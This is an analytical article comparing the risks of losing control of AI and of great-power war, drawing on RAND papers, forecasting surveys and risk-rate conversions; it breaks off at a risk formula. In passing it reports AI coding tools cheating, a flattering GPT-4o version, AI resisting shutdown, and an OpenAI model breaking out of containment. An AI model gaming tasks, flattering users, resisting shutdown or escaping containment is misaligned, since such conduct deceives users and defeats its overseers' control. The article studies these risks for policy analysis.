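# Catastrophic Risk from AI and Great-Power War: How Security Analysts Compare and Combine Them

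## The two dangers and how they are connected

Security analysts increasingly study two catastrophes together, loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) and war between great powers. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, contain or shut down an AI system whose actions have large-scale effects. Great-power war is direct armed conflict between leading military powers, today mostly nuclear-armed states. In writing on AI, it usually means war between the United States and China. The two dangers are connected because governments regard advanced AI as a source of military power and compete for it. The Federation of American Scientists (2026), a US science-policy group, lists destabilising military activity, loss of control and the spread of weapons of mass destruction among the risks of advanced AI.

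A race to build the most capable AI could make both an AI catastrophe and a great-power war more likely, and a policy that reduces one risk can increase the other. How much this matters depends on a few causal links, some much better supported than others.

### Basic terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all economically and militarily relevant mental work at least as well as people. Mitre and Predd, who lead work on AGI at RAND, a US policy research organisation, use the term similarly in *On the Geopolitics of AGI*. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection of separately written papers, contains differing definitions. In it, the political scientist James Fearon applies "AGI" to everything from existing language models to superintelligence, while Karl Mueller of RAND reserves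 it for AI that can also improve itself. By Fearon's definition AGI already exists, so a claim about what AGI will do to world politics needs checking against its author's definition.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is AI far more capable than people at nearly all mental tasks. Fearon calls phrases like this placeholders and thinks it is more useful to ask what such a system still could not do.

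Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals an AI system acts on and those its developers or users meant it to have. It can be mundane. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who also wrote for the RAND collection, mentions coding systems that sometimes turn in work that only looks like a solution. A misaligned system that its operators can still switch off is a hazard, but they have not lost control of it. Two official definitions of loss of control, both of which appear in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), set different thresholds. The EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI requires only that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The International AI Safety Report requires that systems be outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control". If a company lost control of one model for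 an afternoon, that would arguably meet the EU's definition but not the report's. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) mentions a proposal that would accommodate both definitions by grading cases on severity and persistence.

A first-mover advantage is whatever a state gains by reaching AGI or ASI before its rivals, and it may be small or short-lived. A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let one actor impose its will on all others. The argument for racing depends heavily on the belief that ASI would provide one. According to Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), ASI would give a state a decisive military advantage only if the gain in capability came as a sudden leap and defeated existing deterrents, above all a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. If the improvement were gradual, rivals who saw it could keep pace with their own projects or interfere with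 the leader's. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, stresses that a state would still have to convert AGI into wealth, power and influence, and that this could sometimes prove unworkable.

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes for its own safety make others less safe and prompt them to respond. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account in 1978. The dilemma comes mostly from uncertainty, because a state that cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is for defence or attack will assume the worst. Sarah Kreps applies Jervis's account to AI in the Kreps and colleagues volume. She thinks the problem is worse with AI than with nuclear arms, because outsiders can count missiles but cannot easily observe progress in code, data and private computing clusters.

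A preventive attack aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later, while a pre-emptive attack responds to an assault that the attacker believes is imminent. Writers on AI often blur the two. Brundage writes of "preemptive" action against a rival's AI programme, as do Katzke and Futerman, but the capability they have in mind does not exist yet, so Mueller's word, "preventive", is accurate.

### RAND's five hard problems

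Mitre and Predd published a list of five national security problems in February 2025, and other analysts have since discussed it. Mitre (2025) presented the list to a US Senate subcommittee the following month in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*. The table sets his descriptions beside the two dangers and Fearon's verdicts on the problems.

| Problem | Mitre's description | Which danger | Fearon's verdict |
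|---|---|---|---|
| Wonder weapons | A sudden capability that confers a first-mover advantage, such as a cyber first strike that leaves the victim unable to strike back in kind | War, by speeding up the race | Not likely enough to justify intensive arms racing or pre-emptive attack |
| Systemic shifts | Large-scale adoption of AGI changes the military balance, for instance between precision and mass | War, by moving power between states | The same |
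| Empowered non-experts | AGI acts as a "malicious mentor" to amateurs who want dangerous weapons | Neither directly | Deserves more attention |
| Artificial entities | AGI autonomous enough to count as an actor, possibly misaligned, in the extreme resisting shutdown | Loss of control | No considered view |
| Instability | The pursuit of AGI raises tension and invites miscalculation | War | Deserves more attention, to some extent |

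Instability is the only problem on the list that can arise without AGI. Mitre attributes it to the pursuit of AGI, and argues that what states believe about AGI's feasibility could matter as much as the technology. Loss of control can happen only once AGI exists. This difference in timing comes up again whenever analysts compare the two dangers. Fearon does not address artificial entities, so his doubts about panic over AGI apply to its military effects and not to loss of control.

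Mitre warned in a June 2025 talk that progress on one problem can make another worse, according to *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), a summary by the research company NSI. In a hypothetical case, a government that fears a rival's wonder weapon speeds up its own programme, which leaves less time for work on control and gives the rival more cause for alarm. If the government also hides its laboratories to prevent theft, it adds to the uncertainty that drives the security dilemma.

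### The causal links

Competition can weaken safety work because testing takes time and a developer who skips it may get there first. There is at least some direct evidence of this. Brundage points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all state in their safety policies that they may relax their safeguards if others do. Around 2023, companies sometimes held back a finished model for many months; by 2025, they were reporting outside testing that lasted days or weeks. Better procedures might explain part of the change, but Brundage argues that if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of its GPT-4o model that flattered users, and people kept reporting that AI coding tools cheated. This evidence concerns firms competing for customers, so extending it to states is an argument by analogy, though a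 plausible one. Katzke and Futerman add that a decisive advantage would require an extremely rapid rise in capability, and that, in theory, control is hardest to keep during such a rise.

A race can also raise the risk of war by making states fear a shift in power. According to Katzke and Futerman, a state that expects a rival's ASI to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might attack data centres or chip plants, by cyber or conventional means, in the hope of keeping the war limited. The war might not stay limited. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash write that states might fight to secure the gains from AGI for themselves or to deny them to others. Some strategists want to make use of this fear, as in the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which relies on threats of sabotage for deterrence.

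Fearon, Mueller and Kreps, all writing in the RAND collection, disagree about how strong this link is. Fearon thinks AGI is very unlikely to free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. If he is right, the best reason for a preventive attack disappears. Mueller observes that leaders act on what they believe, so a false belief that AGI would remove this threat could still give them a motive. He also notes that a motive is not enough, because deterrence has to fail as well, and that China's leaders might be content to let the United States develop AGI first and then copy it. Kreps reverses the usual advice to slow down. She argues that if uncertainty in the period before AGI is what causes miscalculation, faster development might be safer, provided that rivals can observe it. Her argument depends heavily on rivals being able to do so, and a race gives states good reasons for secrecy.

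War, or preparation for it, also adds to the danger from AI, because it makes delay more harmful and imperfect systems look acceptable. The US Department of War (2026), called the Department of Defense until 2025, set out this reasoning in a memorandum of 9 January 2026. Its leadership told commanders that moving too slowly is more dangerous than "imperfect alignment", and that they should treat risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". The leadership wants the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of public release. It counts testing and certification hurdles among the "blockers" to eliminate, and a board that meets monthly can waive any requirement not set by statute. One of the seven lead projects develops AI agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The memorandum is good evidence of intent and of how a sense of rivalry can have this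 effect without a war, but it does not show that an unsafe system has gone into service.

Finally, a malfunctioning AI could start a conflict or widen one. Brundage describes a "flash war", by analogy with the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010. Automated systems on both sides would react to each other and do serious damage before anyone understood what was happening. Ordinary error would be enough to cause this, without misaligned goals or a lasting loss of control. Kreps mentions a slower version, in which the effect of a false output grows through several stages of a decision. Mueller is sceptical that wars ever begin by accident, and considers the historical evidence for this view strong. He also thinks it unlikely, at least in the near term, that AI will seize weapons and start a war by itself. *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, published by AI Frontiers, argues with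 similar confidence that no AI will start a nuclear war soon. These objections apply more strongly to AI starting a war than to AI widening one.

Some of these links don't require a race between states. Firms can cut corners for commercial reasons alone, and fear of a power shift requires only that one state pursue AGI and another notice. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a state that thinks it can win the race has less reason to fight, so a close race may even reduce the temptation to attack. But the pressure to skimp on safety is presumably also greatest in a close race, which could therefore make war less likely and an AI catastrophe more likely. War can hasten deployment even when it has other causes, and Mueller gives the example of a war over Taiwan. Malfunction requires only that armed forces rely on automated systems.

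Loss of control could also happen without a race. Brundage notes that nobody yet has a comprehensive method for making AI systems care about what people want, and even a single unhurried project would face that problem. People might also release highly autonomous systems on purpose, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) counts as a form of loss of control. Ending the race would therefore not eliminate either danger.

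### Likelier, worse, or easier to reduce

Someone who calls one danger "greater" than the other may mean that it is more likely, that it would be worse, or that policy can do more about it. Evidence for one of these claims often doesn't support the others.

The likelihood of a danger depends on the period considered, and analysts use "near-term" for very different periods. Brundage, writing in 2025, expected computers to do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from a workshop at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, urges governments to prepare for AGI or ASI within five years. Mueller does not expect AGI before the 2030s, and expects armies and economies to need more than a few years after that to absorb it. Kreps puts full AGI 15 to 30 years away. A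 ten-year comparison would therefore include AGI if Brundage is right and exclude it if Kreps is right, while a war over Taiwan could happen in either case. Forecasters' numerical estimates also depend on the period chosen.

Judgements about AI also go out of date quickly. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* stated that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control, but acknowledged that the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk remained uncertain. In August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* pointed to early signs that highly autonomous, goal-directed systems were an "imminent concern".

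Severity depends partly on the catastrophe threshold, the level of deaths or damage at which a study counts an event as catastrophic. A war between nuclear powers might stop after a limited exchange or destroy major cities on both sides, and a loss of control might be brief or permanent. Katzke and Futerman address the severity of losing control without taking a position on its likelihood. They argue that anyone who believes ASI could overpower a superpower's armed forces must also believe that losing control of it would threaten the survival of the state that built it.

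For a government with a limited budget, what counts is how far a policy reduces expected harm:

Benefit = (cut in probability of war × harm of war) + (cut in probability of loss of control × harm of loss of control)

In an invented example, war has a 10 per cent chance over some period, loss of control has a 2 per cent chance, and the two would be equally harmful. If the same money could reduce the chance of war to 9.5 per cent or the chance of loss of control to 1 per cent, it would do twice as much good spent on loss of control, even though war is five times as likely. Spending could also raise either risk, and the calculation accounts for Mitre's warning about the five problems by counting such an increase as a negative reduction.

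*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) cautions that overestimating the risk of losing control of AI could draw attention away from more immediate and measurable harms. Public bodies already divide their effort differently. South Korea's AI safety institute includes loss of control in its mandate, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation concentrates on cyber threats and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

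These comparisons often weigh catastrophic AI risk against the fear of falling behind a rival, rather than against war. In the exercise behind RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants who gave more weight to falling behind China than to threats to humanity tended to recommend action against China's AI progress. How seriously they considered options that might help American AI development but undermine U.S.-China stability depended on how large they thought the first-mover advantage would be.

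## Expert forecasts and surveys

No AI catastrophe has happened yet, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so analysts cannot estimate either risk by counting past cases. They rely on expert forecasts and surveys instead. Some analysts object to giving such events probabilities at all, but probabilities at least make disagreements visible. They are also easy to misuse. One study counts 50 deaths as a disaster and another starts at ten million, so readers who see only the percentages in a headline could wrongly assume they are comparable. Comparisons at similar death tolls do not show that either risk is clearly greater.

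Much of this work comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys both subject experts and "superforecasters", people who did exceptionally well in earlier tournaments on predicting world events. It usually reports the median answer, with half the group answering higher and half lower.

### AI harm, small and large

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, with superforecasters and members of the public for comparison. Its waves have covered subjects from robotics to security and geopolitics. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the results of the ninth wave, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and dealt with disasters.

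Panellists estimated the chance that, by the end of 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert answered 62 per cent, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happens, there is an even chance it will happen by 2035. They most often mentioned AI errors in critical infrastructure or cyberattacks, followed by military systems.

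This is a low threshold. A single airliner crash can kill more than 50 people, and a long failure of payment systems might cost $100 billion without killing anyone. The event also would not have to involve loss of control. The 62 per cent is a forecast that AI will at some point cause a serious accident or attack, and it is weak evidence about the likelihood of anything on the scale of a nuclear war.

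Another question in the same wave did address a catastrophe on that scale, one directly caused by AI in which more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of a five-year period die before it ends. That would be over 800 million deaths at today's population. Panellists answered under different scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

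| Median expert forecast of an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The median expert also put the chance of a catastrophe of this size from any cause at 15 per cent by 2100 in the rapid scenario. The institute then calculated the share of total risk that each panellist attributed to AI. The median share was about 67 per cent if progress is rapid and roughly 30 per cent if it is slow. The same experts therefore rank AI above or well below all other causes combined, including nuclear war, depending on how fast they are asked to assume AI will improve.

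The ratio also depends on how panellists attribute catastrophes that have several causes. Those who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that a catastrophe not involving it is hard to imagine. On that view, a nuclear war that began with a false warning from an AI system could count as an AI catastrophe. Panellists who gave AI a smaller share treated the other causes as substantial risks in their own right.

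Most of the panel seems to expect slower progress than in the rapid scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the eighth wave of the survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a one in four chance of it happening by 2039. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on nearly all desk-based work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The rapid scenario also requires physical skill, and sets a deadline of 2030.

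The institute has also asked directly how likely its scenarios are, but the answers are hard to interpret. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* argued that panellists had to predict what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, rather than the probability that the scenario comes true. Panellists also disagree a lot, which the medians don't show. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that differences between experts and each expert's own uncertainty contribute about equally to the spread of forecasts.

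*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) describes a Delphi study, a survey in several rounds that lets participants reconsider after seeing how the group answered. In three rounds in late 2025, 272 AI experts rated 24 risks. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), the experts saw a one-in-five chance, within five years, of AI gaining dangerous weapons capabilities or causing mass harm that could kill millions. This figure, which circulated in July 2026, is much higher than the 1 per cent by 2030 that LEAP's experts gave even with rapid progress. The results need not conflict, because "millions" is far fewer than 800 million, and an AI system that could help someone build a weapon has not yet killed anybody. Experts will give much higher answers to a question that counts either outcome.

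### War between nuclear powers

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey of nuclear specialists, conducted with the Open Nuclear Network. Between March and May 2024, 110 experts and 41 superforecasters estimated the probability that by 2045 nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people within a five-year period. The median estimate was 5 per cent among experts, 1 per cent among superforecasters and 10 per cent among a separate sample of 401 members of the public. Nearly all the experts and superforecasters returned that summer for a second survey about policy.

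The experts disagreed widely. The middle half of their answers ran from 1 to 18.5 per cent, while the middle half of the superforecasters' ran from 0.15 to 2.3 per cent. People with high estimates pointed to fighting involving nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the weakening of arms control. People with low estimates pointed to the long record of deterrence, and some doubted that anything short of an extensive attack on major cities could kill ten million people.

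Only part of this forecast of nuclear catastrophe concerns great-power war. Williams and colleagues asked which pair of adversaries was most likely to cause such a catastrophe. Experts who had not chosen a given pair as their specialty typically assigned 20 per cent to Russia and NATO, 20 per cent to the Korean peninsula, 15 per cent to India and Pakistan and 10 per cent to China and the United States. Specialists on China and the United States put that pair at 15 per cent. Taking 10 to 15 per cent of a 5 per cent risk gives roughly 0.5 to 0.75 per cent for a nuclear catastrophe between the United States and China by 2045, though multiplying medians is a crude method.

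Participants thought a smaller war between China and the United States was much more likely. The median expert gave a 10 per cent chance that fighting between the two countries would kill more than 500 people in a single calendar year before 2030, and the median superforecaster gave 6 per cent. For a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, the medians were 25 per cent among experts and 19 per cent among superforecasters. Participants said that either event would roughly double their estimate of the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, although only 36 experts and 11 superforecasters gave usable answers. An invasion would also reveal how bad relations had already become, so the doubling is not purely causal.

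In the second survey, the median expert thought that a secure crisis communications network linking all nuclear-armed states would cut the risk of catastrophe by a quarter, but gave it only a 15 per cent chance of adoption, or 25 per cent with $500 million behind the effort. Taken at face value, these estimates imply that the money would add ten percentage points to the chance of removing 1.25 percentage points of risk, an expected reduction of about 0.125 points. The superforecasters' medians give about a tenth of that, mostly because they thought the risk was lower to begin with. The ninth wave of the LEAP survey did not include comparable questions about AI policies, so these surveys cannot show whether a government would do more good by spending its next dollar on AI risk or nuclear risk.

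The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, polled strategists and foresight specialists from 14 November to 5 December 2025, and its results on war are widely quoted. *Welcome to 2036* (Aylward, Engelke and colleagues, 2026) reports the answers of 447 people from 72 countries, about half of them US citizens. More than 40 per cent expected another world war within ten years, meaning a multifront conflict among great powers. Of these, 43 per cent thought it would start over Taiwan or in the East or South China Sea. Seventy per cent of all respondents believed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within the decade. Fifty-eight per cent expected that by 2036 there would be AGI, which the survey defined as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities "across any task".

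These percentages are shares of people, not probabilities. If every respondent put the chance of world war at 45 per cent and predicted only what seemed more likely than not, the share predicting war would be zero. It would rise to 100 per cent if they all moved their estimates to 55 per cent. "40 per cent expect a world war" therefore can't be compared directly with "a 5 per cent chance of nuclear catastrophe".

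The question set no death toll either, and many respondents evidently had a conventional war in mind. Only 22 per cent expected any state or terrorist group to use a nuclear weapon in the same decade, so close to half of those who foresaw a world war must have thought it would stay non-nuclear. A year earlier, the Atlantic Council's *Welcome to 2035* (2025) reported that 48 per cent of its 357 respondents expected nuclear use. Amy Woolf, a nuclear policy specialist who commented on the newer results, suggests that people had become less worried about Russian use in Ukraine. Because the share fell by more than half in a year, the answers probably reflect the news more than any stable view of the next decade.

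The Atlantic Council came closest to comparing AI with war when it asked for the single biggest threat to global prosperity. War between major powers drew 30 per cent of answers, and job losses and disruption from technologies such as AI drew 14 per cent. These answers give some indication of economic worries but do not measure concern about loss of control of AI.

### What security practitioners fear

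The people who would have to manage both dangers are harder to survey. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, surveyed 111 current and former officials, military officers and technical experts between 30 April and 15 July 2026, and published the results in *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026). Nearly half had worked in the Defense Department. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, funded and partnered on the project.

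Seventy-two per cent of respondents put misuse by adversaries, such as the creation of biological or cyber weapons, among the three main AI threats to US national security, making it their greatest concern. Automated disinformation came second. Neither loss of control nor a clash with China was in the top two. In military settings, respondents worried most that AI would speed up decisions beyond what human commanders could follow.

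Still, 33 per cent of the practitioners expected AI to operate beyond human control within ten years, with no way to regain it. That wording is close to the strict definition of loss of control in the International AI Safety Report, so the result is striking even though it is a minority view. On rivalry, 54 per cent expected AI to raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China. A higher risk of escalation is a much weaker claim than the permanent loss of control over AI, so the larger percentage does not show that practitioners consider rivalry the greater danger.

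*Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that 96 per cent of respondents agreed that people, not AI, should make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and 89 per cent opposed autonomous AI control of nuclear command, control and communications systems. The 42 specialists who answered the nuclear questions were more divided about milder uses. Half found the integration of AI into these systems concerning, while 21 per cent viewed it positively. They were most afraid of mistaken or ambiguous warnings, and of officers trusting AI too readily under time pressure.

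Survey respondents gave the probability that AI would cause at least ten million deaths by 2050, and separately the level of risk at which they would stop pushing to maintain US leadership in AI. Of those who answered both questions, 61 per cent gave a probability at or above their own limit. This suggests that many security professionals would not accept unlimited risk to maintain US leadership. But the 61 per cent includes people who gave the same round number for both, and the press release refers to a majority of national security experts without saying that the figure covers only those who answered both questions.

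The institute's staff have overstated another finding. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) summarises the launch event, where a speaker said respondents were "very confident" that AI would escape human control within ten years. The published figure is the 33 per cent given above.

The survey's timing probably affected its results. It opened just after Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos, a model it at first withheld, and closed shortly before news that an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, the report's lead author, is sure that incidents of this kind would have influenced the answers. If so, 33 per cent is best treated as a baseline that predates the most relevant evidence.

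*How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. The survey collected 362 responses from members of the council and of partner institutions between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Respondents thought that military AI makes great-power conflict more likely, through loss of control of autonomous systems, faster cyberattacks and rushed decisions. Fifty-three per cent expected a conflict between the United States and China to fragment the governance of AI, while more than 70 per cent expected a serious AI accident to bring governments' rules closer together. These are opinions about mechanisms and include no probabilities of catastrophe, but they support the view that war would make AI harder to govern.

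### One tournament, both dangers

The results of an AI panel and a nuclear survey are hard to compare because they come from different people, and some people are more pessimistic than others in general. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament partly avoids this problem because the same participants forecast several global risks. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before ChatGPT was released. The 89 superforecasters and 80 experts debated the risks in teams and revised their forecasts, with prizes for accuracy and persuasion.

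The table gives the medians for 2100. "Catastrophe" means that more than 10 per cent of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" means that fewer than 5,000 people remain. Forecasting Research Institute staff reported the nuclear figures, and Hadshar and the institute reported the AI figures.

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts on the risk in question |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear catastrophe | 4% | 8% |
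| AI catastrophe | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear extinction | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| AI extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

The figures in the superforecasters' column can be compared directly because the same people answered every row. Over the same time horizon, they thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to kill nearly everyone. Their ranking of the two risks therefore reversed when the death threshold rose. Many forecasters argued that some people in remote places and in the southern hemisphere would survive a nuclear war, which helps to explain the low figure for nuclear extinction.

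The figures in the experts' column are harder to compare because each group judged its own field. The nuclear figures come from 13 nuclear specialists and the AI figures from AI specialists, and people may choose a field because they already think it is dangerous.

Experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for both dangers, but the gap was much wider for AI. For catastrophe, the gap was ten percentage points for AI and four for nuclear weapons. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* notes that few participants changed their minds, despite months of argument and payment for persuading others. For nuclear war they at least had a common history, but they disagreed about the base rate it implied. Some took the base rate of nuclear catastrophe to be zero, while others counted one or two hostile uses in 77 years. One team remarked that this choice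 could change an estimate by a factor of ten or more. Participants also disagreed about nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause.

People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear weapons and engineered disease. This is a good reason to compare risks using the ratios within each person's answers, as LEAP did in 2026, rather than the medians of two panels.

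McGuire and Ottinger estimate in *Formosa* that an invasion of Taiwan would raise the chance of a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 by about 1.5 percentage points. Nuclear war accounts for 0.9 points of this, and AI and biological risks together for 0.6. The increase would equal 8 per cent of the total risk from all causes that the tournament's experts forecast, and 17 per cent of the total that the superforecasters did. This is one analyst's forecast, and the 0.6 is presumably its least certain part, but few others have tried to quantify how much a war could add to the danger from AI.

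### Yearly rates and unequal thresholds

Forecasts with different horizons can go on a common scale. If a risk stays constant, and its probability over *T* years is *P*, then

yearly rate = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*T*)

The nuclear experts' 5 per cent over 21 years converts to 1 − 0.95^(1/21), or about 0.24 per cent a year. The LEAP experts' 62 per cent over 24.5 years converts to 1 − 0.38^(1/24.5), or about 3.9 per cent a year. The table applies the same formula to other expert medians.

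| Expert estimate | Threshold | Probability and period | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI harm event (Forecasting Research Institute) | 50 deaths or $100 billion | 62% over 24.5 years | 3.9% |
| US–China fighting (Williams and colleagues) | Over 500 deaths in a year | 10% over 5.7 years | 1.8% |
| Nuclear catastrophe (Williams and colleagues) | Over 10 million deaths | 5% over 21 years | 0.24% |
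| AI catastrophe, rapid progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | Over 10% of humanity | 5% over 24.5 years | 0.21% |
| Nuclear catastrophe, 2022 tournament (Forecasting Research Institute) | Over 10% of humanity | 3.4% over 28 years | 0.12% |
| AI catastrophe, slow progress (Forecasting Research Institute) | Over 10% of humanity | 1% over 24.5 years | 0.04% |

These forecasts cannot be meaningfully compared because they set different thresholds for harm, and choosing different pairs can make either AI or war look likelier. Comparing the 3.9 per cent for the AI event with the 0.24 per cent for the nuclear one makes AI look sixteen times as likely, but the nuclear event's death threshold is 200,000 times as high, and the AI event might kill no one. Comparing the 1.8 per cent for fighting between the United States and China with the 0.21 per cent for an AI catastrophe makes war look nearly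 nine times as likely. Converting to yearly rates removes the difference in time horizon but not the difference in threshold.

No formula removes that second difference, because one would need to know how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises, and this may differ between the two dangers. The 2022 superforecasters' nuclear estimate fell by a factor of about 54 between catastrophe and extinction, while their AI estimate fell by a factor of less than six.

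The closest available comparisons are between estimates that share a threshold. For the death of a tenth of humanity, the nuclear rate of 0.12 per cent lies between the AI rates for slow and rapid progress. For ten million deaths, the median nuclear expert gave a 5 per cent chance by 2045. In the Institute for Security and Technology's survey of practitioners, 40 per cent of respondents saw at least a 5 per cent chance that AI would kill that many people by 2050, so the median estimate was below 5 per cent. These comparisons involve different people in different years, but they suggest that the two risks are broadly similar in size. Which is larger depends on AI progress and on who is asked.

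Forecasters seem to assume a constant annual rate for nuclear weapons, since the 2022 experts' answers for 2030, 2050 and 2100 all work out at 0.11 or 0.12 per cent a year. The same assumption doesn't fit the LEAP medians for AI under rapid progress, which imply about 0.2 per cent a year until 2050 and half that afterwards. These experts see the next few decades as more dangerous than later ones, which a single average would not show.

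Even for one survey, the yearly figure depends on how the analyst pools the answers. The Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* used an early version of the 2024 nuclear data, with 117 experts and 43 superforecasters, and estimated about 0.092 per cent a year. That is well below the expert median of 0.24 per cent and about double the superforecasters' 0.05 per cent.

### The forecasters' record

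Nobody can yet score forecasts for 2045 or 2100, but shorter-term questions offer some guidance. The Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's forecasts on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. Both also underestimated AI progress. Their similar accuracy on these questions gives no reason to prefer either the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk or the experts' high ones.

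AI has continued to surprise forecasters. In LEAP's eighth wave, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80 per cent success rate. The record measured by METR was 1.5 hours when the wave opened. On 8 May, before the wave closed, METR credited a preview of Claude Mythos with 3.1 hours. In 2025, according to Murphy and colleagues, the median LEAP expert saw a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026, as Live Science reported, OpenAI published an AI-found solution to the one on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

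These misses matter for the comparison because the same panel thinks rapid progress makes an AI catastrophe about five times as likely. If its members underestimate how fast capabilities advance, their catastrophe estimates should perhaps move towards the ones they gave for rapid progress. This doesn't necessarily follow, because a forecaster can misjudge how soon a system will do a task and still be right about how people will contain it.

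Forecasts of nuclear attack, if they erred, overestimated the risk. In a 2005 survey for the US senator Richard Lugar, the median estimate among 79 security experts was a 20 per cent chance of a nuclear attack within ten years, as Williams and colleagues recount. No attack occurred, but an event with a 20 per cent chance fails to happen four times in five, so this hardly refutes the estimate. It doesn't support the higher estimates either. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2023) examined judgements from 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which states would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders, where accuracy also declined faster with time. Knowledge of a subject can therefore improve forecasts over decades, but only on some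 subjects, and the study covered slow-moving developments, not sudden catastrophes.

Most of the evidence for superforecasters' skill comes from questions with much shorter horizons, of one to six months. Estimates of small probabilities can also depend on how people are asked to express them. In the Forecasting Research Institute's public survey alongside the 2022 tournament, people who answered in odds, such as one in a million, gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought that the tournament's participants would be less susceptible to this effect. That seems likely, but even a much weaker effect could exceed the difference between 0.38 and 3 per cent.

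The results also depend on who takes part. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk unusually seriously, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, and those who stayed may have been the most comfortable with arguments about the end of the world. Among the surveys on war, the nuclear survey had very few participants from East Asia, about half of the Atlantic Council's respondents were American, and 84 per cent of those who told the Council on Foreign Relations where they were based lived in North America. Estimates of the chance of war between the United States and China therefore reflect little of what Chinese strategists expect, although those expectations would help determine whether such a war happens.

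## Risk frameworks for combining the two dangers

A government that divides one budget among several dangers needs some way to compare them. In a study for the US Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency, RAND (2024) assessed six hazards together: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes, asteroid and comet impacts, and sudden, severe climate change. Analysts who put AI catastrophe and nuclear war on one scale have no past cases to count, so they have to break each into parts and rely heavily on judgement.

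### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

US intelligence and homeland security agencies often use a simple formula:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

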